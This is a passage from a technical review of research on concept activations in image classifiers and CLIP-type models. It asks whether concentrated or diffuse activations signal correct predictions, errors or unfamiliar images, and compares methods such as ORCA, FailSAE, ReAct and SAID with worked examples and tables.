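If the clearest evidence is in a few tokens, averaging over the whole image should dilute it. Suppose a distant bird covers 4 of a photograph's 196 patches, and the activation is 5 in each of those patches and 0 elsewhere. The average is about 0.10. A photograph with no bird but a faint activation of 0.15 in every patch has a higher average and a much lower maximum.

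Goldberg and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether a photograph contains a concept. Their own rule uses only the most active token and says that the concept is present if that token passes a threshold. They chose the threshold and the layer for each concept on separate validation images, and did the same for the other activation-based rules. With linear classifiers as concept vectors in Llama, the F1 scores for whole photographs were:

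| Photographs | Most active token | Average of tokens | Class token | Asking Llama directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The advantage was smaller on OpenSurfaces, which labels materials such as wood and leather, than on Pascal, which labels objects and their parts. The rule also did best in most text tests, though another method usually beat it on a partly synthetic set of sarcastic posts.

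Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only 5–10% of in-concept tokens passed. A lower threshold accepted more of the object's real patches but made detection worse. In most photographs containing a concept, no more than about one in five of the concept's tokens was a SuperActivator.

Part of this follows from the rule itself. One token above the threshold is enough for a false alarm, and a photograph has hundreds of tokens. If 2% of out-of-concept tokens passed the threshold and tokens were independent, 98% of 196-patch photographs without the concept would produce a false alarm. At 0.1%, 18% still would. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the true rates would be lower, but any rule based on the maximum needs a strict threshold. The other tokens may therefore contain information despite the 5–10% figure. The stronger evidence for the tail is that the maximum did better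 than the average, which uses every token.

Sparse autoencoders were an exception. With latents from an autoencoder trained on a late layer of CLIP, the maximum and the average both had an F1 of 0.58 on COCO, and the choice of threshold made little difference. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty removes weak activations and shrinks strong ones, so the strongest tokens stand out less. How concentrated a concept is across patches therefore depends on both the kind of concept vector and the network.

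The strongest tokens can also improve a heatmap. Goldberg and colleagues averaged the SuperActivators in a photograph and compared each patch with that average instead of the general concept vector. On COCO, the resulting maps matched the outlines at least as well as the ordinary maps for all nine heatmap methods they tried. In one kitchen photograph, the ordinary map for "person" also highlighted jars and pans, while the new one was mostly confined to the person.

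A patchy heatmap is therefore not evidence that a concept is absent or only weakly detected. A car with three bright patches and twenty dim ones may be typical of a concept that the model represents clearly enough to detect. But CLIP and Llama are general-purpose pretrained transformers that were not trained to choose from a fixed list of labels, so these experiments provide no classifier confidence to compare with the pattern. The explanation also relies on self-attention, which ResNet-50 does not have. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet has it and might develop the same tail, but Goldberg and colleagues did not test one.

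## Do concentrated activations go with confident and correct predictions?

Published experiments give fair support to the claim that some concepts are associated with errors. They have barely tested whether confident predictions come with a few strong concepts and doubtful ones with many weak ones, though this seems natural to expect. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, because right and wrong predictions could differ in which concepts are active without differing in how concentrated the activations are.

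A concept bottleneck model scores an image for a list of concepts and then chooses the label from those scores alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) gives each class a learned template of the concepts that should be present, and measures uncertainty as the distance between the template and the image's scores. In a small example, the template is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the image's scores are (0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2). The differences add up to 1.4. The largest, 0.5, comes from the seventh concept, which should be absent.

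Three invented images show how little the distance has to do with concentration:

| Image | Concept scores | Effective number | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the expected concepts | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Only unexpected concepts | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 8 |
| One expected concept | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 |

The image that matches the class perfectly is exactly as concentrated as the one that does not match it on any concept. The most concentrated image lacks three of the four concepts it should have. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat both unusually sparse and unusually dense patterns as outliers.

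Their distance is not clearly better than an ordinary probability at finding errors, though. They tested both on photographs of 200 bird species, rejecting an image when no class passed a threshold set on separate images. The distance rule kept 47% of the images and classified 95% of those correctly. Logistic regression on the same concept scores kept about 70% and classified 92% of those correctly. The distance rule was three points more accurate on the images it kept, but it made about 20 fewer correct predictions per 100 images tested.

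### Counting the predicted class's concepts

Nguyen and colleagues base their confidence score on a count of concepts. Their method, ORCA (Ordinal Ranking of Concept Activation), starts with a list of K concepts for each class. CLIP scores the image for every concept of every class, and ORCA keeps the K concepts with the highest scores. The predicted class is the one with the most concepts among these K, and the confidence is its share of them. A clear photograph of a camel should score higher for humps and a shaggy coat than for any concept of another class.

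One of their examples is a photograph of a ship with a road in view, which a standard model confidently labels "automobile". Suppose K = 10 and the ten most activated concepts are five for automobile (such as "four wheels"), three for truck (such as "trailer") and two for ship. ORCA still predicts "automobile", but with a confidence of only 5/10. A photograph of a real car might have nine automobile concepts in the top ten and get a confidence of 9/10.

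A second version gives higher-ranked concepts more weight. With K = 10, the weights are proportional to log 11 for the highest concept, log 10 for the next, and so on down to log 2. The confidence is 0.55 if the five automobile concepts rank 1st, 2nd, 4th, 6th and 9th, and 0.62 if they take the top five places.

These results are for CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches. "Averaged concepts" is an older method that averages each class's concept scores and applies softmax to the averages.

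| Data set | Method | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Softmax on class names | 79.4 | 72.9 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet | Averaged concepts | 80.8 | 71.3 | 63.2 |
| ImageNet | ORCA, plain count | 80.8 | 69.2 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet | ORCA, weighted | 80.9 | 71.7 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax on class names | 88.9 | 58.7 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Averaged concepts | 89.3 | 58.8 | 88.8 |
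| CIFAR-10 | ORCA, plain count | 87.3 | 50.5 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ORCA, weighted | 89.0 | 52.7 | 90.0 |

ORCA's advantage in AUROC on ImageNet is about 1.4 points. Averaging the concepts without any counting gives the same advantage, so the gain seems to come from describing classes by their concepts. On CIFAR-10, the weighted version nearly ties with softmax, and the plain count does slightly worse. ORCA's clearest benefit is in FPR95, which the plain count lowered by 3.7 points on ImageNet and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. But on RESISC45, a set of satellite and aerial scenes, its FPR95 was worse than softmax's, with 86% of the errors let through compared with 80%.

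The comparison has other weaknesses. The methods predict different labels, so each has its own errors to find, and one method's errors may be easier to find than another's. For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues chose the concepts that scored highest on average with images of each class. This requires labelled images, which softmax on class names does not need. The plain count also produces many ties. With K = 10 it can take at most ten values, so there may be no threshold that accepts exactly 95% of the correct predictions.

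ORCA measures the extent to which the strongest concepts belong to one class, so its success is not evidence that concentrated patterns are reliable. A perfect score requires ten strong concepts. If humps were extremely active but the other nine camel concepts were weaker than those of other classes, the activation would be concentrated on one concept, yet the camel's score would be only 1/10. ORCA also uses only the order of the concepts, so it doesn't measure how much stronger one is than the next.

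Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest, if anything, that several concepts agreeing on a class are better evidence than one dominant concept. When they tested different ways of weighting the concepts on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the worst was an exponential weighting that relied mostly on the single highest concept. On CIFAR-100, failure detection also improved as they raised the number of concepts per class from 5 to 20.

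Because CLIP's scores come from its final embedding, ORCA can't show at which layer the predicted class's concepts pulled ahead.

### Predicting errors from an autoencoder's latents

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to turn each token at the second-to-last layer of CLIP's vision encoder into 49,152 latents. They averaged each latent over the tokens, kept the 300 largest averages and set the rest to zero. A five-layer network then used these averages to predict one of four outcomes: a correct label, or an error on an ordinary, corrupted or attacked image. The corruptions included blur and noise. The attacks, usually called adversarial, were changes designed to make the classifier fail.

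The training had three stages. The autoencoder first learned to rebuild the tokens, and then the error predictor learned from its latents while the autoencoder stayed fixed. Finally, Ma, Liu and Zhu trained both together, so the latents themselves changed to become more useful for predicting errors. The AUROC for telling right from wrong predictions, with all kinds of error combined, was:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
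|---|---|---|---|
| FailSAE | 93.9% | 85.6% | 81.4% |
| FailSAE without the joint stage | 82.1% | 73.4% | 70.2% |
| Same approach on raw tokens | 77.6% | 68.2% | 64.6% |
| ORCA, weighted | 85.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |

The joint stage added 11 to 12 points, though it also used more training images. The latents of an ordinary autoencoder were therefore much less informative about errors than the main result suggests. They still did better than the raw tokens. Since the autoencoder computes its latents from those tokens, it can't have added information about errors, but it may have made the information easier for a small network to learn. The results also depend on the model. The results above are for CLIP with 16-pixel patches, and on ImageNet the three other models that Ma, Liu and Zhu tried had AUROCs of only 70.5% to 75.0%.

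The mix of images makes it hard to compare these numbers with others. ORCA's weighted version had an AUROC of 80.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' test, but 60.5% here. The two tests also used different CLIP models, but the corrupted and attacked images here probably account for much of the drop.

Such a mix can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose half of the wrong predictions come from attacked images, none of the correct ones do, and a detector can recognise only attacks. It ranks every correct prediction above the wrong predictions on attacked images, and ties the correct predictions with the remaining wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, although on ordinary photographs it would be no better than guessing. The real data are less extreme, because corrupted and attacked images that CLIP still labelled correctly count as correct.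 But FailSAE, unlike ORCA, had learned from examples of the same corruptions and attacks.

Ma, Liu and Zhu did not include plain softmax confidence among their four comparison methods, so the experiment shows that the latents can predict errors, but not that they do so better than CLIP's own confidence.

A trained predictor also doesn't measure concentration. Suppose a correct prediction has activations of 8 for wheel and 2 for window, while a wrong one has 8 for blur and 2 for glare. Both have an effective number of 1.6. A predictor can separate them perfectly by learning that blur is associated with errors, even if every image in the data set is equally concentrated. The same applies to *ViLU* (2025), which trains a predictor directly on CLIP's mistakes.

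Keeping only the 300 strongest latents, 0.6% of the dictionary, gave the best accuracy in predicting the four outcomes. Using all 49,152 lowered accuracy only slightly, from 88.1% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10, from 76.8% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100, and from 73.0% to 72.1% on ImageNet. The strongest latents evidently hold most of the useful information. But this doesn't show that right predictions have more concentrated patterns than wrong ones, because the limit of 300 is the same for both.

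The more interesting finding concerns which latents are active. Ma, Liu and Zhu called a latent class-specific if the ten images that activated it most came from few classes, and ambiguous or style-related if they came from many. They then listed the 1,000 latents that were most often active for each outcome:

| Outcome | Class-specific | Ambiguous or style-related |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 703 | 297 |
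| Error on an ordinary image | 586 | 414 |
| Error on a corrupted image | 616 | 384 |
| Error on an attacked image | 627 | 373 |

The shift was largest for ordinary images, so it isn't only a side effect of blur or attacks. For photographs of triumphal arches that CLIP misclassified after corruption, the list of latents for that class lost one for the underside of an arch and gained one without a clear subject.

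However, these counts cover whole sets of images, so a single wrong prediction could have as many active class-specific latents as a right one. If those latents varied more from one wrong prediction to the next, fewer would be common enough to reach the top 1,000. The joint training also made the latents more class-specific on average, so an ordinary autoencoder might show a different shift.

In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) use the link between particular concepts and errors more directly. A vision-language model lists the concepts in each image, and a Concept Failure Ratio estimates how likely each concept is to go with an error. They found that the ratio adds useful information to the classifier's probabilities and other signals. Since the concepts come from a separate model, the ratio doesn't measure how active they are inside the classifier.

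### Concepts that go with uncertainty

Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, looked for concepts that go with low confidence whether or not the label is right. Their method has four steps:

1. Classify each image repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average probabilities. If one run gives (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, although each run alone has only 0.47 bits.
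2. Fit two bell curves to the uncertainty values, one for certain images and one for uncertain ones. The curves turn each value into a probability that the image is uncertain.
3. Cut the images into patches and factorise their activations separately for the certain and the uncertain images. This gives two concept dictionaries.
4. Use Sobol indices to find how much each concept affects the probability from step 2, and draw heatmaps of the important concepts.

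They illustrate the method with an image of a white wolf. A ResNet-50 adapted to ten dog breeds had labelled it "Samoyed". An ordinary concept explanation of the label pointed to a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while the explanation of the uncertainty pointed to a wolf's head, fur and legs. A viewer who saw only the ordinary explanation would have found nothing wrong with the label.

The two explanations use different dictionaries, which may be why only one has wolf concepts. The wolf is also not one of the ten breeds, so the example involves an unfamiliar image rather than a mistake between familiar classes.

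The same is true of much of the evidence from their rejection test. Each of 20 runs used 1,000 images, 40% of them from classes the ResNet-50 had not been trained on. Roberts and colleagues rejected a growing share of the images and measured accuracy on the rest. One strategy used only an image's most active concept, rejecting the image early if that concept was important for uncertainty. This strategy did better than rejecting by total uncertainty at medium rejection rates and worse at high ones.

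Another strategy combined the concept with the probability from step 2. It kept the probability positive if the most active concept came from the uncertain dictionary and made it negative if the concept came from the certain one. It then rejected the images with the highest values first. This strategy had the best average result over all rejection rates, and its difference from total uncertainty was statistically significant. The rule is a little odd, because among images with a "certain" concept it rejects one with a probability of 0.1 before one with 0.9. Its success suggests that the result depended mostly on which dictionary the concept came from.

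After about 20% of the images had been removed, both strategies removed unfamiliar images faster than total uncertainty did. Roberts and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to this, so the test gives little information about errors on familiar classes.

They also tested whether the concepts could distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. They took 1,000 photographs of dogs, spoiled a tenth of them with blur or other noise, and added 150 images of unfamiliar things. The task was to filter out the spoiled images and keep the unfamiliar ones, which could be useful for further training. Adding up the activations of the noise concepts gave an average area under the curve of 88.4, compared with 79.9 for total uncertainty. (The curve plots the share of useful images among those kept, so this is not an AUROC.)

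Total uncertainty is at a disadvantage here because both a blurred dog and an unfamiliar object can raise it. The concept method also had help, because Roberts and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognise noise to mark the noise concepts in the dictionary, a task meant for a person. The result shows that activations can help explain why a classifier is uncertain, once someone knows which concepts represent noise.

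Concept importance did slightly worse than concept activation on this task, at 86.1. Roberts and colleagues suspect that changing one concept in an image that is already very uncertain hardly changes the uncertainty, so the Sobol indices have little to measure.

None of these tests measures concentration. The rejection strategies depend on which concept is most active, and would treat an image the same way whether that concept had 90% of the activation or 10%.

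### Do confident predictions have fewer active concepts?

No published study seems to correlate the concentration of an image's concept activations with an image classifier's softmax confidence. Researchers could test for a relationship without much difficulty by computing the effective number of concepts for each image at each layer, correlating that number with confidence, and then checking whether that number still separates right from wrong predictions that have the same confidence.

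The closest existing result is in *Concept-SAE*, where Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small network at each of several layers to score an image for a fixed list of concepts. They computed the entropy of the scores and averaged it separately over right and wrong predictions. For a vision transformer of the CLIP type on ImageNet, the averages were:

| Layer | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
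|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.225 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.207 |
| 6 | 0.180 | 0.206 |
| 8 | 0.163 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.186 |

Ding and colleagues write that entropy was consistently higher for wrong predictions, but it was lower at layer 0 and almost the same as for correct predictions at layer 10. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, wrong predictions had higher entropy at all six layers tested, but only by 0.002 to 0.008. The gaps were larger, 0.030 to 0.040, in a ResNet-18 that classified faces as male or female. These averages don't show how much the entropy of right and wrong predictions overlaps, so it is unclear how useful entropy would be for judging a single prediction.

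Ding and colleagues treat each score as the probability that one concept is present, so this entropy is highest for scores near 0.5 and apparently doesn't measure spread across concepts. For example, four concepts that each score 1 have zero entropy, although the activation is spread evenly over them. If one concept scores 0.5 and the others 0, the entropy is positive, although all the activation is on one concept. The result suggests that wrong predictions tend to have more concepts with scores near 0.5, which could happen in either a concentrated or a diffuse pattern.

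In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the active concepts, or latents, in a vision transformer that marks the pixels belonging to a tumour. They classed a scan as a failure if the marked area overlapped too little with the correct one. On prostate scans, failures had fewer and weaker active latents than successes. The averages differed by more than 1.8 standard deviations, and by more than 1.2 on a second data set that they had not used for training.

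This is evidence against a simple rule that fewer active concepts mean a better prediction. But activation can still be spread evenly across fewer, weaker latents, so the count alone doesn't show that failures were more concentrated. The active concepts also differed in one pair of scans, where latents for the surrounding anatomy were active in both the success and the failure, but a tumour latent was strong only in the success. Tumour size might also explain part of the difference, since a large tumour covers more patches and may be easier to mark.

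Ma, Peng and colleagues then trained a failure detector on latents from different depths. Its F1 score was 44.5% with early layers, 50.4% with middle layers, 57.6% with deep layers and 63.5% with all of them, so the earlier layers added information that the deep ones lacked. On the second prostate data set, the detector had an AUROC of 73.6%, compared with 50.0% for the highest softmax probability, which is no better than guessing, so the latents held information about failures that the confidence did not. As with FailSAE, though, it took a trained detector to find this information, and marking tumours is a different task from choosing one label for a whole image.

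*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) provides a more direct result on concentration, from language models. As tasks became harder in any of four ways, the activations at the last layer became concentrated on fewer entries, which also goes against the natural expectation. The paper proposes that concentration rises early in training, while the model is selecting features, and that activations later become denser for inputs that get enough training and stay comparatively sparse for the rest. A proof in a simplified model of training supports this explanation.

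These were raw activations rather than concepts, and difficulty is not the same as low confidence. But if the same held for image classifiers, a highly concentrated pattern at the last layer would be a reason to trust a prediction less.

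## What do the activations look like for unfamiliar images?

A classifier with no class for orchids has no basis for high confidence in any label it gives a photograph of an orchid. Such images are a good test of whether activations can be used to detect unfounded predictions. The published evidence conflicts. Unfamiliar images seem to produce weak, flat patterns in one vision transformer, but in a ResNet-50 they produce a few activations that are far too high.

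### A profile for each class

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a top-k autoencoder on the class tokens of a ViT-B/16 vision transformer. The autoencoder turns the 768 numbers of an image's class token into 7,680 latents and keeps only the 128 most active (k = 128). The researchers then averaged the latents' activations over all the ImageNet training images of each class to get a class activation profile, which shows how active each latent usually is for a class such as plant pots or rosehips.

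Most classes have quite different profiles. When Oh and colleagues compared the top 5% of latents for each class, most pairs of classes shared almost none. Related classes were the exception. The profiles of "Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky" had a cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.03 for "Shih-Tzu" and "passenger car".

The next test used photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal images, that belong to no ImageNet class. The photographs that the transformer labelled "plant pot" clearly activated the core latents of the plant pot profile and barely activated those of the rosehip profile. This is partly expected, because the transformer computes its label from the same class token that the autoencoder describes. But the core latents were less active than for real plant pots, and the same was true on average across classes and for other sets of unfamiliar images.

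Oh and colleagues also plotted the latents' activations in order, from the strongest in the class's profile to the weakest. The curve starts with a high peak and drops steeply for familiar images, but it is lower and flatter for unfamiliar images with the same label.

Their score for detecting unfamiliar images has four steps:

1. Take the predicted class's profile and keep the 15% of latents with the highest averages, which is 1,152 latents.
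2. Take the activations of the same latents for the new image.
3. Divide each list by its total, giving shares q₁, q₂ and so on for the class and p₁, p₂ and so on for the image.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i). It is zero if the two sets of shares are identical, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar image.

Suppose a class has only four core latents, with average activations of 10, 5, 2 and 1:

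| Image | Core latents | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of the class | (10, 5, 2, 1) | 0 |
| Same pattern at half strength | (5, 2.5, 1, 0.5) | 0 |
| Flat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.35 |
| One latent only | (18, 0, 0, 0) | 0.59 |

Halving every activation does not change the score, so the score does not use the overall weakness that Oh and colleagues observed. The image with all its core activation in one latent scores worse than the flat image because its shares are even further from the class's, so the score does not measure flatness either.

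### How well the profiles detect unfamiliar images

Oh and colleagues tested the score on five sets of unfamiliar images. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain classes similar to ImageNet's, so they are near-OOD, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far-OOD. These are the averages for the ViT-B/16:

| Method | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 63.8 | 81.0 |
| Divergence from the class profile | 41.0 | 87.3 |
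| RMDS | 43.4 | 87.6 |
| MDS++ | 39.5 | 88.7 |

The improvement over softmax confidence is large, but most of it comes from the far-OOD images. On iNaturalist, the FPR95 fell from 42% to 18%. On SSB-Hard, it fell only from 86% to 82%, so about four out of five of its images were still accepted as familiar.

RMDS and MDS++ measure how far an image's activations are from the average for a class, without using an autoencoder. RMDS compares this distance with the distance from the average for all images, while MDS++ first rescales the activations to a standard length. RMDS had the best AUROC in the main comparison. Oh and colleagues report MDS++ results separately for each set, and the averages of those results are slightly better than the profile score's on both measures. Sparse latents therefore don't seem necessary for good detection.

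The reported average FPR95 of 41.0% may also be a little too low, because Oh and colleagues chose the number of latents and the value of k that minimized it. AUROC varied little between settings.

The method did less well on Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. Its FPR95 was 43.6%, compared with 57.9% for softmax confidence and 43.9% for RMDS, and its AUROC of 86.0% was below RMDS's 86.7%. (A summary table in the paper lists RMDS's FPR95 as 41.4%, but the results for the five sets average 43.9%.) Oh and colleagues think that local attention gives Swin's profiles a less distinct peak. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the method's FPR95 was 45.4%, worse than the best older method's 40.2%.

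In these results, unfamiliar images activate a class's usual latents differently. Because the individual latents were not labeled, we can't tell which visible properties are missing.

### Flat compared with what?

The order of the latents in those plots comes from the class rather than the image, so the flat curves don't necessarily mean that unfamiliar images produce diffuse patterns.

Suppose an orchid that the classifier calls "plant pot" has an activation of 1 in each of the four core latents and 14 in a latent outside the profile. Its core is a flat line in the plot, but 78% of its activation is in the latent outside the profile. Its activation is more concentrated than the typical plant pot's, with an effective number of latents of 2.3 compared with 3.0.

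Averaging flattens the curve further. Suppose seven unfamiliar images have the same weak core, but each has its activation of 14 in a different latent outside the core. Their average is 1 in each core latent and 2 in each of the seven others. The average has an effective number of 10.5, compared with 2.3 for each image. Averaging images of real plant pots flattens the curve much less, because they tend to activate the same latents.

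Oh and colleagues' curves use the class's order and average over many images, so they can't rule out this explanation. They show that activations for unfamiliar images are diffuse relative to the class, but not whether they are diffuse within each image. Each image can have up to 128 active latents, so activation missing from the core may be in other latents.

The divergence also leaves out everything outside the core. An image with core activations of (10, 5, 2, 1) gets a perfect score of 0 even if a latent outside the core has an activation of 14. This fits the Familiarity Hypothesis, which *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attributes to Dietterich and Guyer. They propose that many detectors recognise new kinds of objects by the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Such detectors may mistake a familiar object for a new one when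 something covers part of it.

### A few units driven too high

An older experiment shows that strong activation can accompany unfounded predictions. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) studied the 2,048 averages, which they call units, that ResNet-50 passes to its final linear layer. The mean activation was nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet photographs but varied much more on iNaturalist photographs, where some units had sharply higher means.

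These peaks can raise the logits. Suppose a class has a weight of 1 on each of four units. A familiar image with activations (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6) gets a logit of 3.0. An unfamiliar image with activations (0.1, 4.0, 0.1, 0.2) gets 4.4, even though 91% of its activation is in one unit.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, ReAct, lowers every activation above a limit c to c. With c = 1, the familiar image's logit stays at 3.0 and the unfamiliar image's drops to 1.4. They set c at the 90th percentile of activations for familiar images, which was 1.00 in their ResNet-50.

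"ReAct: Out-of-distribution Detection With Rectified Activations" mostly combines ReAct with the energy score, log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit of class k. The energy score tends to be higher for familiar images. For the dog photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, it is 4.17. Adding 10 to every logit would raise the score to 14.17 but leave the confidence unchanged.

Clipping lowered the energy score's FPR95 on iNaturalist from 55.7% to 20.4%. The average over four sets of unfamiliar images fell from 58.4% to 31.4%, while accuracy on familiar images dropped from 75.1% to 73.8%. Clipping helped ordinary softmax confidence less, lowering its FPR95 from 67.0% to 58.3%. The limit has to be reasonably high. With the limit at the 65th percentile, the energy score's FPR95 rose to 74.6%, because clipping removed too much of what distinguished familiar images.

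The cause of the peaks is less clear. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel with averages from the training images, and these averages may not suit unfamiliar images. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the averages from a batch of unfamiliar images, the peaks disappeared and AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 90.0% to 99.6%. Recalculating the averages isn't a practical way to detect unfamiliar images, since it requires knowing in advance that the whole batch is unfamiliar. Batch normalisation is probably not the whole explanation, because networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had unusually uneven activations on unfamiliar images.

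### Sorting each image by its own activations

Sun and colleagues plotted each unit's mean activation over many images, which doesn't directly show how concentrated the activations are in a single image. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come closer to testing this. They sort each image's activations from highest to lowest before averaging, so the first position holds the image's strongest activation, whichever unit it comes from. In the orchid example, all seven images would have 14 in first position, so the average there would also be 14.

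In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images had flatter activation patterns than familiar ones, with weaker top activations and stronger low-ranking ones. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, every set of unfamiliar images showed the reverse.

Guglielmo and Masana also compared top shares, the part of an image's total activation that lies above a chosen percentile of its own activations. They did this for four classifiers, one each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. In three of the four, unfamiliar images had lower top shares than familiar ones at most percentiles. Neither concentrated nor diffuse activation is a general sign of an unfamiliar image.

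SCALE, an older method, relies on familiar images having more diffuse activations than unfamiliar ones. It multiplies all of an image's activations by e^(1/s), where s is the top share, so the multiplier is 3.5 when s is 0.8 and 7.4 when s is 0.5. Diffuse images therefore get larger logits and tend to look more familiar. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, this raised the AUROC of the energy score from 84.0% to 90.4%. On CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar images were the more diffuse ones, it lowered the AUROC from 90.0% to 85.2%.

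Guglielmo and Masana's own method removes differences in concentration altogether. They average the sorted activations of familiar images to get a reference list, then replace each image's highest activation with the highest value in the list, its second highest with the second, and so on. If the reference list is 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, an image with activations (0.1, 4.0, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7). Every image then has the same values, and only their positions differ.

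This improved the energy score's AUROC for all eight combinations of network and data set that Guglielmo and Masana tested. For a ViT-B/16, it rose from 72.4% to 81.5%. Accuracy on familiar images changed by at most about 0.2 percentage points. A classifier can therefore still work, and a detector can improve, when activations are equally concentrated for every image. Most of the useful information seems to be in which units are active. Concentration can still help in a particular network, since SCALE reached 90.4% on the ResNet-50, compared with 86.6% for Guglielmo and Masana's method.

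Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, studied InceptionV3, another classifier trained on ImageNet. They multiplied activations by the weights that carry them to the next layer, and counted a connection as significant if its product was large relative to the receiving neuron's total input. More connections were significant for ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, than for ordinary photographs. This pattern is more diffuse, but it describes weighted connections rather than activations alone, and the classes in ImageNet-R are familiar to the network.

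### ReAct on transformers and newer networks

ReAct worked very well on ResNet-50, but in Oh and colleagues' comparison on the ViT-B/16 it did slightly worse than the simplest baseline, plain softmax confidence. Its average FPR95 was 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for softmax confidence. It still did much better than the energy score without clipping, which had an average of 88.5%.

ASH, which sets an image's weaker activations to zero, did much worse, with an AUROC of 52.2%. *CORE* (2026) attributes this failure to layer normalisation, which leaves a transformer's activations more evenly spread than those of a network with ReLUs. Guglielmo and Masana point to negative activations as another problem. The version of ASH that rescales activations uses the same ratio as SCALE, and this ratio is meaningless when the total includes negative activations.

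Training matters as well as architecture. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet in different ways. ReAct performed at or near its best on the version with the original training, and worse on more accurate versions trained with newer methods. They conclude that newer training changes the activation patterns ReAct relies on. So even in a ResNet-50, a few very high activations are a warning sign only if the network's training produces that pattern on unfamiliar images.

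### Comparing an image with its class at several layers

Most of these detectors use only the end of the network. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the image with the predicted class at several layers. Their method, SAID, uses a separate top-k autoencoder at each of four depths, which they number 4, 7, 10 and 13 for the ViT-B/16. As in Oh and colleagues' method, they average the codes of each class's training images. The score is

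S = (1/n) Σ_l (z_l · μ_l) / (‖z_l‖ ‖μ_l‖),

where n is the number of layers, z_l is the image's code at layer l and μ_l is the predicted class's average code there. This is the average cosine similarity over the layers, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. Unlike FailSAE, it requires no examples of errors for training.

SAID uses all the latents, so strong activation outside the class's usual latents lowers the score. In the four-latent example, the image with core activations of (10, 5, 2, 1) and 14 in an outside latent had a divergence of zero, but its cosine similarity with the class is 0.63. The orchid, whose core activations are weak and flat, has a similarity of 0.11.

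Over eight sets of unfamiliar images, SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4% on the ViT-B/16 and 89.6% on ResNet-50. The best of the seven other methods had 89.4% and 89.3%. But three of the eight sets are handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and medical images of COVID-19 patients, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. On the five sets that Oh and colleagues also used, the averages are lower:

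| Network | Method | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | SAID | 88.9 | 38.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Divergence from the class profile | 87.3 | 41.0 |
| ResNet-50 | SAID | 84.0 | 46.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Highest logit | 84.3 | 50.1 |

SAID performs slightly better than the divergence score on the transformer. On ResNet-50, SAID's AUROC is no better than that of the highest logit, although SAID's FPR95 is lower. The highest logit requires no autoencoder or activations from other layers.

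The most informative layer depended on how the images differed from ordinary photographs. SAID detected Textures and ImageNet-C best in earlier layers. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions. On a two-dimensional map of the codes, these corrupted photographs were clearly separate from ordinary ones at layers 4 and 7, where they were partly grouped by type of corruption, but the two sets largely overlapped at the last layer. NINCO, which contains new classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains new styles, were easiest to detect at the last layer.

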